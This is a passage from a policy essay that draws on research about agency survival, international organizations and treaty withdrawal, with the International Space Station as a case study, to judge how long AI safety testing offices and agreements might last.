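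Some of the estimates also rest on very few cases. Only 59 agencies in the data had fixed terms, and only 11 of those had a single head, so the 24-year figure is shaky. The effect of fixed terms is uncertain too, with a 95% range from a lifespan one-fifth shorter to one nearly three times as long. Party balancing has a larger and clearer effect, but only 23 agencies had it.

### The dangerous years

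Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that agencies' hazard of termination started low, rose to a peak and then mostly declined. The peak came at about year five in the raw data and between years five and twelve in their main models. This matches neither of two simple predictions. If agencies gather supporters as they age, their hazard should be highest at birth and fall from then on. If they depend on the coalition that created them, it should start low and climb as that coalition breaks up.

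They explain the curve by what politicians learn. Nobody knows at first whether a new agency will be competent or loyal, and most of the evidence comes from occasional scandals and failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough evidence. A decade without a disaster gives them some reason to trust an agency. Congress may close one that fails badly, as it did with the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis. Safety agencies are especially vulnerable to this because their failures make the news and their successes usually don't.

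Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that another explanation would produce the same curve. The founding coalition might weaken over the first few years while the agency slowly gains new supporters. Under either explanation, a quiet first few years are poor evidence that an agency is safe. For an office that opened in 2023, the risk would peak between 2028 and 2035.

The same study also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large, even though politicians nearly always justify closing an agency as a way to save money. Closing one costs money up front, for severance, for moving its duties elsewhere and for concessions to its supporters in Congress.

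Programs can outlive the agencies that run them, so figures for programs are useful too. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 in *After Enactment* (2010). They found that a program's survival and budget both depended on how far the party balance in Congress had shifted since the program was enacted. They also found that programs were most at risk in their first decade, which agrees with Patashnik's warning about new laws.

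This changes the advice to defend a commitment early, because an agency whose risk of termination peaks at five years or later can survive its first change of president and still have its highest-risk years ahead.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Few American agencies have been as well protected from the president, because the office was created by statute, belonged to the legislative branch and did not have to submit its budget to White House review. In Lewis's model, a statutory agency with that budget exemption has a median life of 64 years, but the office lasted only 23. Under the model, an agency of this type has a little under a one-in-four chance of ending that early.

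In 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, and the next year they cut off the office's funding. Their leaders said they were trimming Congress's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the office for moving into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its charter. The office was safe from that resentment while Democrats held the majority.

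Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the 1972 law. The office's insulation protected it only from the president, not from Congress.

The case also shows a weakness in how Lewis measures hostility. Richard Nixon, a Republican, was president when the office began, so Lewis classifies Bill Clinton as an unfriendly president in 1995, but the push to close the office came from Republicans in Congress. A change of party is a rough measure of opposition to a particular agency, and this kind of error probably makes the effect of hostile turnover look smaller than it is.

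### What the statistics count

An agency can end while the commitment behind it continues. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. The Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four older narcotics agencies, and Lewis has to count this as four endings even though the purpose was tougher enforcement.

The opposite error, counting an agency as alive when it is no longer effective, matters more for safety. Lewis counts an agency as alive if it has only changed its name or moved intact into a larger department. By that rule, the American testing office would count as having survived, if it were large enough to be in the data. Carpenter and Lewis also leave out agencies that are starved of funding but not closed, which they argue is rare and often leads to formal closure anyway. Even so, the 4% average hazard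 measures only termination, and the hazard of losing an effective agency must be higher.

Congress does not assign statutes and fixed terms at random, so they may not be the only cause of the differences in survival. Congress may write an agency into law because the agency's work already has broad support, in which case the support explains some of the extra years. A testing office that got its statute by a narrow vote might then not last as long as the table suggests. The comparison could also understate how much insulation helps, because Congress often insulates an agency when it expects a hostile president, and insulated agencies may therefore face more danger than others.

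Lewis's results held up when he controlled for several alternative explanations, including what the agency does and whether the government was divided when the agency was created. But he had no measure of how popular each agency was. He also had no direct evidence that insulated agencies stay closer to Congress's wishes, which he acknowledges is an assumption.

### After USAID

These numbers come from decades when presidents mostly accepted that they could not close an agency with a basis in law without Congress. When Nixon began dismantling the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1973 without waiting for Congress, a federal judge stopped him.

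The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran most American foreign aid. John F. Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, and a 1998 law recognized it as a separate agency while folding two others into the State Department. USAID survived a serious effort to abolish it in 2001. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump froze foreign aid, and within weeks his administration had put most of USAID's staff on leave. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of its programs. On July 1, the State Department took over what was left. Congress had not passed a law abolishing the agency, though later that month it canceled about $8 billion in foreign aid at Trump's request.

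The end of USAID fits part of the statistics very well. Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress when it began, and Republicans controlled both when it ended, which is the most dangerous combination in Lewis's data. The case fits other findings less well, because USAID was 64 years old, decades past the peak hazard, and the federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion. One agency cannot refute an average, since some agencies still end when the hazard is low. USAID is also a famous case and therefore a biased sample.

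The way USAID ended casts more doubt on the estimates than the fact that it ended. In the older data, agencies created by statute lasted longer at least partly because a president who wanted to close one had to persuade Congress first. The administration emptied USAID in less than six months and involved Congress afterward. If later presidents can do the same, the increase from 10 years to 16 in the table is too large. Working out by how much would require a full count of which agencies have ended since 2025 and which have only lost their staff.

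### After Trump v. Slaughter

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) weakened a different set of protections. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump cited none of these grounds and told the two commissioners that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

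On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her 6–3. It held that the commission uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who uses that power on his behalf. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on to create independent agencies. The dissenting justices counted dozens of agencies whose leaders had similar protection. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Trump also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products. The ABA Journal described the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists.

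Fixed terms are still legal, but for agencies like this one they now set only the longest time an official can serve without reappointment. Party-balance rules have also weakened, because a law that caps one party at three seats on a five-member board does little if the president can dismiss the other two members and leave their seats empty. Exemption from White House budget review is weaker too, because Trump ordered the budget office in February 2025 to supervise independent agencies' spending. The 24-year and 38-year medians in the table therefore describe legal designs that Congress can no longer fully reproduce for an agency with executive power.

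Such agencies will not necessarily close sooner. If Lewis is right, Congress has less reason to defend them once the president controls them, but a president also has less reason to abolish an agency he can direct. Closures could fall while conversion becomes more common. The ruling ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence, but the agency still counts as surviving by Lewis's measure.

Fixed terms may never have delayed presidential control for long. Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, whose work Lewis cites, found that presidents typically gained control of the National Labor Relations Board within about two years just by filling vacancies. The ruling removes a delay of about that length. This matters if a dangerous AI system might arrive during the delay, but it matters little for a commitment that has to last until 2040.

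The Court left some exceptions open, saying that its opinion should not decide the status of the Federal Reserve, which has its own history. The Court ruled the same day, on narrow grounds, against Trump's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

The exception that matters most for AI concerns offices whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature". The Court noted that an earlier case had treated such powers as a way of helping Congress legislate, but did not rule on whether Congress may protect the people who hold them. An office that tests AI models and reports its findings to Congress might qualify, but one that could order a developer to withdraw a model almost certainly would not. Congress may therefore be able to shield the head of an AI testing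 office from the president only if the office has no power to act on its results. Congress would also have to keep funding the office every year, as it stopped doing for the Office of Technology Assessment.

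## Survival statistics for treaties and international organizations

International organizations usually outlast American agencies. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended.

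Only 47 of the organizations, or about 8%, ended within ten years of their founding. This count is exact because the data cover at least ten years after every founding. At the average hazard rate for American agencies, about a third would have ended in that time.

### How organizations end

Cooperation continued after many of the 218 endings. A successor took over in 61 cases, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, and 40 organizations merged with another or became part of it. Members formally dissolved 58, let the founding treaties of four expire, and stopped using 48. So about 110 organizations, or one in five of all those founded, are known to have ended without a successor.

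Technical and scientific organizations had a hazard about 40% lower than economic ones, after accounting for size, region and membership rules. Security organizations had a hazard about 80% higher than economic ones if replacement by a successor counts as survival. Organizations with more members also lasted longer, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that this may be partly because successful organizations attract members.

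The First World War shows the same pattern on a small scale. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it. These included nine of the 12 European organizations but only four of the 25 global ones. Both security organizations ended, while 17 of the 19 technical ones survived, including the bodies that coordinated telegraphs and international mail.

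Two of the three European survivors were commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube. The Danube Commission collected fees from ships, could borrow money and issued binding rules without asking its members each time. After the war it lost Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey as members, but it kept working until 1939. Because it had its own income, members could not easily weaken it by withholding money, and the levy on AI developers suggested earlier would offer similar protection.

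An international network of AI testing offices would resemble a technical organization if it only agreed on how to measure models. If it also limited which models countries could build, the stakes would be closer to those of a security organization, and its risk of ending would probably rise.

Prominence also seems to help organizations survive. Dijkstra and Debre (2022) found in *The Death of Major International Organizations* that major organizations end at much lower rates than minor ones. Only 21 major organizations have ended since 1815.

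### Organizations that do little

The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organization, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president. Its members next met in full in 2012. A list of existing organizations would have included it throughout those eighteen years.

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) devised a test to find such cases among 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. An organization was dead if a standard yearbook listed it as inactive. If it was active, Gray compared its members' trade with the amount predicted by an economic model, based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared language, border or colonial history. If the model predicted $100 million in trade, for example, an organization whose members traded only $80 million was a "zombie", and one whose members traded $100 million or more was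 alive.

By this test about 52% of the organizations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. So roughly two in five of those that still existed were making little progress on the job their members had given them.

The test can misclassify an organization that has taken on a new purpose. The Economic Community of West African States never did much for trade, but from 1990 it developed what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Judged on trade alone, this change looks like failure. An idle organization may also pass the test if trade is high because of some other agreement.

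Gray found that organizations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act without constant approval from member governments, and if their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there. The Caribbean Community, for example, put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous, and later struggled to fill senior posts as conditions worsened. An AI testing body has a similar hiring problem in any city, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more.

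Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, offers a more general test, which compares an organization's recent meetings and outputs with its own past. An organization counts as stagnating if it keeps meeting but produces less, and as declining if both meetings and outputs fall for a sustained period. For an AI testing office, the obvious output is published evaluations, and by that measure the American office's silence about its test results is a bad sign, even if its staff are busy.

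Stagnation can have some value, though. The organization that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe lost its main purpose in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961. Gray argues that a dormant body can cheaply preserve legal authority and institutional memory until political conditions improve. This would work less well for AI, because after five years of dormancy a testing office would still have its authority, but its tests would be too outdated to use.

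### Countries that leave and return

Countries threaten to leave international organizations much more often than they leave. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of these threats. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals across 534 organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide.

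Their explanation is that withdrawal is usually a bargaining move. In 2018, for example, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, won better postal rates, and canceled the withdrawal before it took effect. In an earlier study from 2019, the same two researchers examined about 200 withdrawals from 493 organizations since 1945. Countries were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and nationalism was not a key factor.

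Power inside an organization seems to give even an unsympathetic government a reason to stay. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, but only a handful of these were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations it belongs to. It stayed in the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes.

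Many countries that leave an international organization later rejoin it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share at 40% in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), and in 2026 they put it at about half. The 2024 paper also lists 12 organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011. All of them survived, and the United States rejoined six.

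| Organization | US announced withdrawal | US returned | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| Interpol | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |

The median gap between leaving and returning is 14 years. If the United States left an AI safety agreement in 2027 and returned after 14 years, researchers would record the withdrawal as temporary, but the country would have been outside the agreement until 2041.

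Elections can also change a country's membership, as they have for the United States in UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Ronald Reagan took the country out, George W. Bush rejoined, Donald Trump withdrew again and Joe Biden rejoined. Trump has since decided to withdraw once more, effective December 31, 2026.

The 2024 paper used survival models on 532 organizations and found that a member's withdrawal typically did not noticeably raise the chance that the organization would end. A founding member's withdrawal, however, multiplied the hazard of ending in the following year by about five. This estimate probably rests on a handful of cases, and in some of them the founders left because the organization was already failing.

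The paper also reports that organizations were *less* likely to end after an economically powerful member left.

 

The estimate is so extreme that almost certainly no organization in the data ended in the year after a powerful member left. But organizations end so rarely that, even if these departures had no effect, one would expect fewer than one ending after the 100 in the data. A powerful member's departure can also lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017.

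Countries do seem to lose something by leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research by Averell Schmidt, who found that countries that withdraw from treaties get a reputation for inconsistency, and that other countries then ratify fewer treaties with them. Future treaties and a reputation for consistency are part of the future value that a successor gives up by breaking an inherited promise.

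### New leaders and old alliances

Withdrawal counts lump together leaders who made a promise and leaders who inherited it. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested whether this distinction matters in military alliances. They expected a new leader to matter mainly if that leader came to power with the backing of different groups in society than the previous one. A new president usually depends on much the same supporters as a predecessor from the same party, but not as a predecessor from the other party.

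A study of bilateral alliances between 1919 and 1989 found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early when a new leader had a different base of support from the previous one. In democracies, such a change had no clear effect. One explanation is that democratic leaders need broad public support and share power with legislatures, so their foreign policy shifts less when the government changes.

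Democracies may also keep their alliances because they promise less. They tend to prefer pacts that oblige them to consult in a crisis over pacts that oblige them to fight.

Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll applied the same idea to votes in the UN General Assembly from 1946 to 2008, in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015). Countries changed their voting more when a new leader had a different base of support from the previous one, and again the effect was stronger in non-democracies. Changing a UN vote is easy, so this is better evidence of what new leaders want than of which promises they will break.

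These results suggest that the survival formula should count changes in the governing coalition instead of every change of leader. They are also somewhat reassuring about whether democracies keep their commitments, but the alliance data end in 1989. Since then, the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, each time after the presidency changed parties.

### Duration, escape and exit

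Treaty drafters can decide in advance how a commitment may be suspended or ended. A duration clause sets an end date. An escape clause lets a country suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving the treaty, as trade rules do when a surge of imports threatens an industry. An exit clause lets a country leave permanently after giving notice.

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that states choose such clauses to fit the problem they face. For instance, they are more likely to set an end date when they are unsure how an agreement's benefits will turn out, because the end date gives them a chance to renegotiate.

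That uncertainty is severe in AI, so a fixed term of perhaps five years looks attractive. But a hostile successor could let such an agreement lapse by declining to renew it, as with an annual budget. An agreement with no end date but with scheduled revisions of its technical rules would avoid this.

Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that easy exit can make deeper promises possible. Suppose a demanding agreement would give a country an 80% chance of gaining 5 and a 20% chance of losing 30. The expected result is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, so the country refuses to join. If it could leave early and limit the loss to 10, the expected result would be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and it would join. Without an exit clause, negotiators might have to settle for a shallow agreement that changes little.

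Helfer recognized that the same clause makes it easier to leave opportunistically. This is a bigger drawback for AI safety than for most subjects, because a government is most likely to leave when a dangerous capability looks valuable, which is when the other members most need it to stay.

The notice period can soften this trade-off. Most international organizations require six months' to a year's notice. Trump gave a year's notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and Biden canceled the withdrawal in January 2021, before it took effect. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the year ended within his own term, and the United States left. A four-year notice period would always include a presidential inauguration, so a successor would have a chance to cancel. But it would make countries more reluctant to join, and a government can stop cooperating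 while it waits to leave.

### Do treaties change what states do?

Treaty research has a selection problem, because countries may join treaties that require what they already plan to do. Suppose 50 of 100 countries already plan to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and only those 50 join a treaty that requires testing. Every member then tests and no other country does, so the treaty looks perfectly effective although it has changed nothing.

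Several scholars, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had observed that states mostly obey their treaties without any threat of punishment. They attributed most violations to vague wording, limited capacity or a lack of time. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They called the size of the required change an agreement's depth, and argued that deep agreements need enforcement because the temptation to cheat is larger.

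Later researchers disagreed about the effect of an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that these countries were already different when they signed, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. The dispute is partly about which hidden differences a statistical method can remove, and more data of the same kind would not settle it.

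Compliance after a change of leadership is a better test of whether treaties affect behavior than ordinary compliance is. The leader who signs a treaty presumably wanted it, but if a successor who opposes it still complies, the treaty itself may be part of the reason. The finding that democracies keep alliances after a change of coalition is therefore evidence against the view that treaties only record intentions, though only mild evidence, because both coalitions may have liked the alliance.

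An agreement can also require more of countries after they sign it. A promise to withhold dangerous models requires little until a valuable model fails a safety test, so perfect compliance before that point would be almost no evidence of compliance afterward.

Staying in an alliance is also easier than fighting for it, so a country can remain a member in good standing until it breaks its promise. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2018 that states honored their alliance commitments in war only about half the time between 1816 and 2003. This probably understates how reliable alliances are, since an attacker is more likely to start a war when it expects the victim's allies to stay out.

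### Fast-moving technology

Few of the organizations in these datasets had to govern a technology that changed greatly within a few years. The International Telecommunication Union is perhaps the most encouraging case. Governments founded it in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it now coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Its members revise the radio rules at conferences every three or four years.

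But countries follow shared radio rules largely because interference hurts everyone, including whoever causes it. A limit on AI development would require a country to give up a possible advantage over its rivals, and it would need revising far more often than every three or four years.

The statistics also lag behind events. If an organization stops working without formally dissolving, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts it as dead only after ten years of inactivity. An international AI safety body that stopped work in this way tomorrow would count as alive until December 2036.

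## Case history: space stations

The International Space Station has a weak legal basis. The United States joined the 1998 agreement behind it through an executive agreement, which the Senate never ratified, and any partner can leave on a year's notice. Congress funds the American share one year at a time. Yet the program has survived seven changes of president since Ronald Reagan announced it in 1984, six of them between parties, and none of the five partner space agencies has left.

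The station program's survival may be partly luck. At the average hazard rate for American agencies, a little under one in five would last as long as the program has. Choosing to study the station because it is still flying also introduces survivorship bias, so its supposed strengths need testing against space and science programs that shared some of them and failed.

### How the station survived its founders

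Reagan approved the station although his staff were united against it and doubted NASA's estimates, according to The Space Review's *The next logical step becomes logical*. NASA planned to have it in orbit by 1992 for $8 billion, which excluded launch costs. Reagan also invited allies to take part, and in September 1988 Canada, Japan and ten European countries signed agreements to contribute to what was then called Space Station Freedom.

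NASA redesigned the station several times to save money, but the total cost kept rising while the station's planned capabilities shrank. Eccles, Guidi and Rathjen of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programs, report that NASA had spent $11.2 billion (in 1995 dollars) on these earlier versions by 1993. No part of the station was yet in orbit. On June 23, 1993, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against an amendment to end the program.

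Russia joined only after that vote. Bill Clinton wanted post-Soviet Russia to work with the West, and American officials feared that unemployed Russian engineers would take their missile skills to hostile states. The partners invited Russia in December 1993. When opponents tried again to cancel the station in June 1994, they lost 278 to 155. Fifteen governments signed the new agreement in January 1998, the first module reached orbit that November, and crews have lived aboard continuously since November 2000.

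In 2004 George W. Bush planned to stop using the International Space Station about five years after its completion, which he expected around 2010. Its European and Japanese laboratories had not yet been launched. Congress instead extended the station's life to 2020, then to 2024, and in 2022 to 2030.

### Contracts in many districts

One common explanation for the station's survival is that NASA spread the work widely. In the 1980s it divided the design among centers in Alabama, Texas, Maryland and Ohio. Each center had its own main contractor, and the contractors hired suppliers in many other states.

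To see how spreading contracts across districts wins votes, suppose a program spends $10 million a year in each of 218 House districts, a bare majority of the 435. Canceling it would save taxpayers $2.18 billion a year, or about $5 million per district. Each of the 218 districts with contracts would lose twice as much as it saved. If all the money went to one district, the other 434 members would have a reason to cancel the program. The pressure to keep a widely spread program is usually stronger than this arithmetic implies, because workers notice a lost job more than taxpayers notice a small saving.

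The Superconducting Super Collider shows the limits of this explanation. Managers of the planned particle accelerator, a 54-mile ring under Texas, had also placed contracts in most states. The day after sparing the station, the House voted 280–150 to end the collider. The Senate tried to save it, but Congress canceled it that October. By then its builders had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

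In 1993 both projects had runaway costs and strong support from Texas, but the collider's permanent jobs would all be in one place. Dozens of sites had competed to host it, and many members of Congress lost interest once Texas won. The physicist Steven Weinberg recalled a senator telling him that the project had a hundred supporters in the Senate and would have two once the site was chosen.

But the station also had signed agreements with allies, while the collider had attracted little of the foreign money its backers had promised. Clinton also lobbied harder for the station. The two votes probably affected each other, since members who had just spared one expensive project could show thrift by ending the other. With so many differences, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of contracts, but it does show that having suppliers in most states was not enough to save the collider.

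### What a statute saved from Constellation

The Constellation program is better evidence of suppliers' influence. It was Bush's plan to return astronauts to the moon by 2020, using the Orion capsule and two new rockets, Ares I and Ares V. Congress wrote its goals into law in 2005. After an expert commission found the program unsustainable without much more money, Barack Obama proposed canceling it in 2010.

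Eccles and colleagues describe Richard Shelby, a Republican from Alabama, and Bill Nelson, a Democrat from Florida, defending the parts of the Constellation program based in their states. The law that Congress passed that September kept Orion and ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, using existing Constellation contracts. Contractors kept their work, but the Ares rockets ended, and for several years NASA had no plan to land on the moon, which had been the purpose of that work.

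Surviving in this way can leave a spacecraft poorly suited to its new mission. Constellation's engineers had designed the first version of Orion to carry crews to the space station, and had planned a more capable version for the moon. Later administrations assigned the first version to an asteroid mission and then to the moon, without the planned upgrades. As a result, Orion carries too little propellant to enter and leave a low lunar orbit as the Apollo spacecraft did. NASA planned Gateway, a small station in a more distant orbit that Orion could reach, partly to get around this limit.

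The rocket first flew in November 2022, about six years after the date Congress had set. That year, NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four flights with Orion would cost $4.1 billion. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review by Congress's auditors, Orion accounts for almost three-quarters of the $4.7 billion in cost overruns across NASA's major projects in development. The law protected the hardware very well, but it left NASA less free to choose something better.

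### What turnover has cost

Eccles and colleagues estimate that NASA spent at least $19 billion over thirty years on development programs that were later canceled. About $7 billion of this went to human spaceflight beyond low Earth orbit and was lost because presidents or Congress changed direction. The canceled Ares rockets alone accounted for $4.85 billion.

NASA's budgets over those three decades totaled roughly $500 billion, so canceled programs took about 4% of its money. That figure leaves out most of the waste inside programs that survived, such as the station's discarded designs. The researchers consider the lost time worse than the lost money. Orion, for example, began in 2004 and did not carry astronauts until April 2026.

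They also cite a Defense Department review of 176 large contracts, which attributed 69% of all cost growth to changes in the work ordered. In space programs, each 1% of added or altered work raised the cost by 1.13%. These figures cover changes of every kind, including technical ones, so they don't show how much of the growth came from new leaders.

Eccles and colleagues accept that some of the canceled programs deserved to end and that finishing them would have wasted more. Ending Ares I removed a serious vibration problem, and Obama's decision to buy crew flights from private companies eventually freed NASA from depending on Russian spacecraft. They also admit that nobody can know how a canceled program would have turned out. Their figures therefore measure what NASA spent on abandoned plans, which is more than the net loss from abandoning them.

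### Hardware the partners cannot separate

When NASA first recruited partners, it kept their contributions off the "critical path", meaning that the United States could finish the station without them. It later made an exception for Canada's robotic arm, which helps assemble the station. Russia's role was much larger. Congress tried repeatedly to keep Russia off the critical path and failed, according to *Structuring Future International Cooperation*, a paper that Cline, Finarelli and other American, Canadian and European space officials wrote around 2002.

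The Russian module Zvezda supplied the first living quarters, and Russian engines have provided most of the regular boosts that keep drag from the thin upper atmosphere from bringing the station down. The American side supplies most of the electricity and the gyroscopes that normally hold the station steady. If either side left, it would endanger its own modules as well as its partner's.

This dependence kept the station going after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, when NASA grounded its fleet and Russian spacecraft carried the crews. But the dependence also had drawbacks from the start. Russia's money problems delayed Zvezda by about two years, which held up the other partners. Cline and colleagues note that being indispensable gave Russia "much leverage to drive a hard bargain".

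Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the hardest test of the International Space Station partnership. The head of Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, suggested that without Russian engines the station might fall on Europe or the United States. That July his successor said Russia would leave after 2024, but Russia later committed to staying until 2028. In July 2026 Roscosmos announced an agreement to operate the station with the United States through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

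Other space projects with Russia ended within months of the invasion. Russia withdrew its rockets and staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana. Europe broke off ExoMars, a joint Mars mission, although its rover was almost ready and needed a Russian rocket and landing platform. The mission depended on Russia at least as much as the station did, but the rover was in storage on Earth, so Europe could wait several years and find replacements for the rocket and platform. The station had people aboard and would have needed replacement engines quickly.

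Mutual dependence therefore seems to protect a commitment best when breaking it would cause immediate damage. Russia may also have stayed because its cosmonauts had nowhere else to go, since it has not yet launched its planned new station. Europe was in a similar position in the 1990s, after it dropped its own spaceplane and the shared station became its only human spaceflight program.

Dependence can also weaken over time. American companies have flown crews to the station since 2020, and American cargo ships have shown they can raise its orbit. Meanwhile, the shared structure has become more dangerous. *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (Turner, 2026) reported that the crew took shelter in June 2026 because of air leaks, which have also strained relations between NASA and Roscosmos. Neither side can easily leave the partnership, even though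 it no longer trusts the other's equipment.

### Barter and rules for changing the rules

The partners knew that their legislatures would dislike sending cash to foreign governments, so they agreed to trade goods and services where possible. Europe, for instance, needed a shuttle flight to deliver its Columbus laboratory. It had European companies build two connecting modules that NASA needed instead of paying NASA for the flight. The partners accepted trades that both sides considered fair, without trying to match them dollar for dollar.

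Barter helps a commitment last because each government spends its money at home, where companies and workers will defend the spending, and its partner gets hardware it would otherwise have to buy. Cline and colleagues wanted future barters to include more than one program, and this has since happened. Europe has covered part of its share of the station's running costs by building the section of the Orion spacecraft that supplies propulsion and power. A government that wanted to leave one program would now have to renegotiate the other.

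There is little evidence on how much barter mattered by itself, because all the partners used it. It also did not remove the pressure of a budget crisis. In 1994 a new Canadian government nearly withdrew because of its deficit, but stayed after scaling back its contribution.

Cline and colleagues drew several other lessons from the negotiations:

- **Agree on a procedure for changes.** The negotiators had not foreseen Russian membership or space tourism, and no text could have covered everything that happened. Many adjustments went through lower-level arrangements, which did not require reopening the main agreement.
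- **Decide by consensus, but name someone to break a deadlock.** NASA chairs the main boards and can decide if the partners cannot agree. A partner that objects can appeal to the next level.
- **Plan how new members will join.** The 1988 agreements had no procedure for this, so admitting Russia took about as long as the original negotiation.
- **Fund the work for several years at a time.** Europe and Canada did so, and their costs grew less than NASA's. The authors acknowledge that NASA's parts were also far more complex.
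- **Leave some disputes unresolved.** The partners disagreed about whether "peaceful purposes" allowed military research, so each applies its own definition in the modules it supplied.

These rules reflect the views of people who had helped run the program, and none was tested against a comparison group. The last rule works on the station because each partner controls its own modules, but it would be risky in an AI safety agreement. If each country used its own definition of a dangerous AI model, the loosest definition could expose all the countries to harm.

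### A new purpose for each administration

Reagan wanted the station to show Western leadership in the Cold War. Clinton turned it into a project for cooperating with Russia. Bush wanted it mainly for research on how astronauts would cope with longer journeys, and Obama used it to create a market for private spacecraft. Its supporters in Congress now present it as a way to keep Americans continuously in orbit until companies have their own stations.

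A space station can serve many purposes, and this one had never had a very precise one. NASA promoted it in the 1980s with the slogan "the next logical step". This flexibility made it easier for each president to adopt a predecessor's project. The station survived a House vote by one vote in 1993 and by 123 votes in 1994, which fits this explanation, although NASA had also reorganized the program and capped its annual spending by then.

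A safety commitment has less room to adapt, because its purpose has to survive. A testing office that takes on a new mission under each president may last for decades but stop protecting anyone.

### Money already spent

People often say that the station survived because the United States had spent too much to stop. Past spending is a good reason to continue only if it has reduced the cost of finishing. Suppose a project would cost 10 in total and be worth 6 when complete. Nobody should start it, but a government that has already spent 7 can pay the last 3 and receive something worth 6.

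By 1993, NASA had spent roughly its entire original estimate for the space station, allowing for inflation, and still needed another $17.4 billion to finish it. Past spending may have swayed members of Congress who did not want to admit a mistake, but it did not prevent the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider or the Ares rockets.

Working hardware gives a better reason to continue, because it is useful every year and can be expensive to remove. NASA cannot simply abandon the International Space Station, which weighs more than 400 tons and would fall out of orbit by itself. In 2024 it gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for a vehicle to steer the station into the Pacific (Space Daily, *SpaceX won a NASA contract worth up to $843 million*, 2026).

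### Artemis and the station in late 2026

Artemis, the moon program that began in Donald Trump's first term, was the first such plan since Apollo to survive a change of party in the White House, when Joe Biden kept it. Eccles and colleagues suggested in 2021 that its promise to land the first woman on the moon would help it last, since few politicians would want to argue against that goal. NASA removed the promise from its website in 2025 but kept the program.

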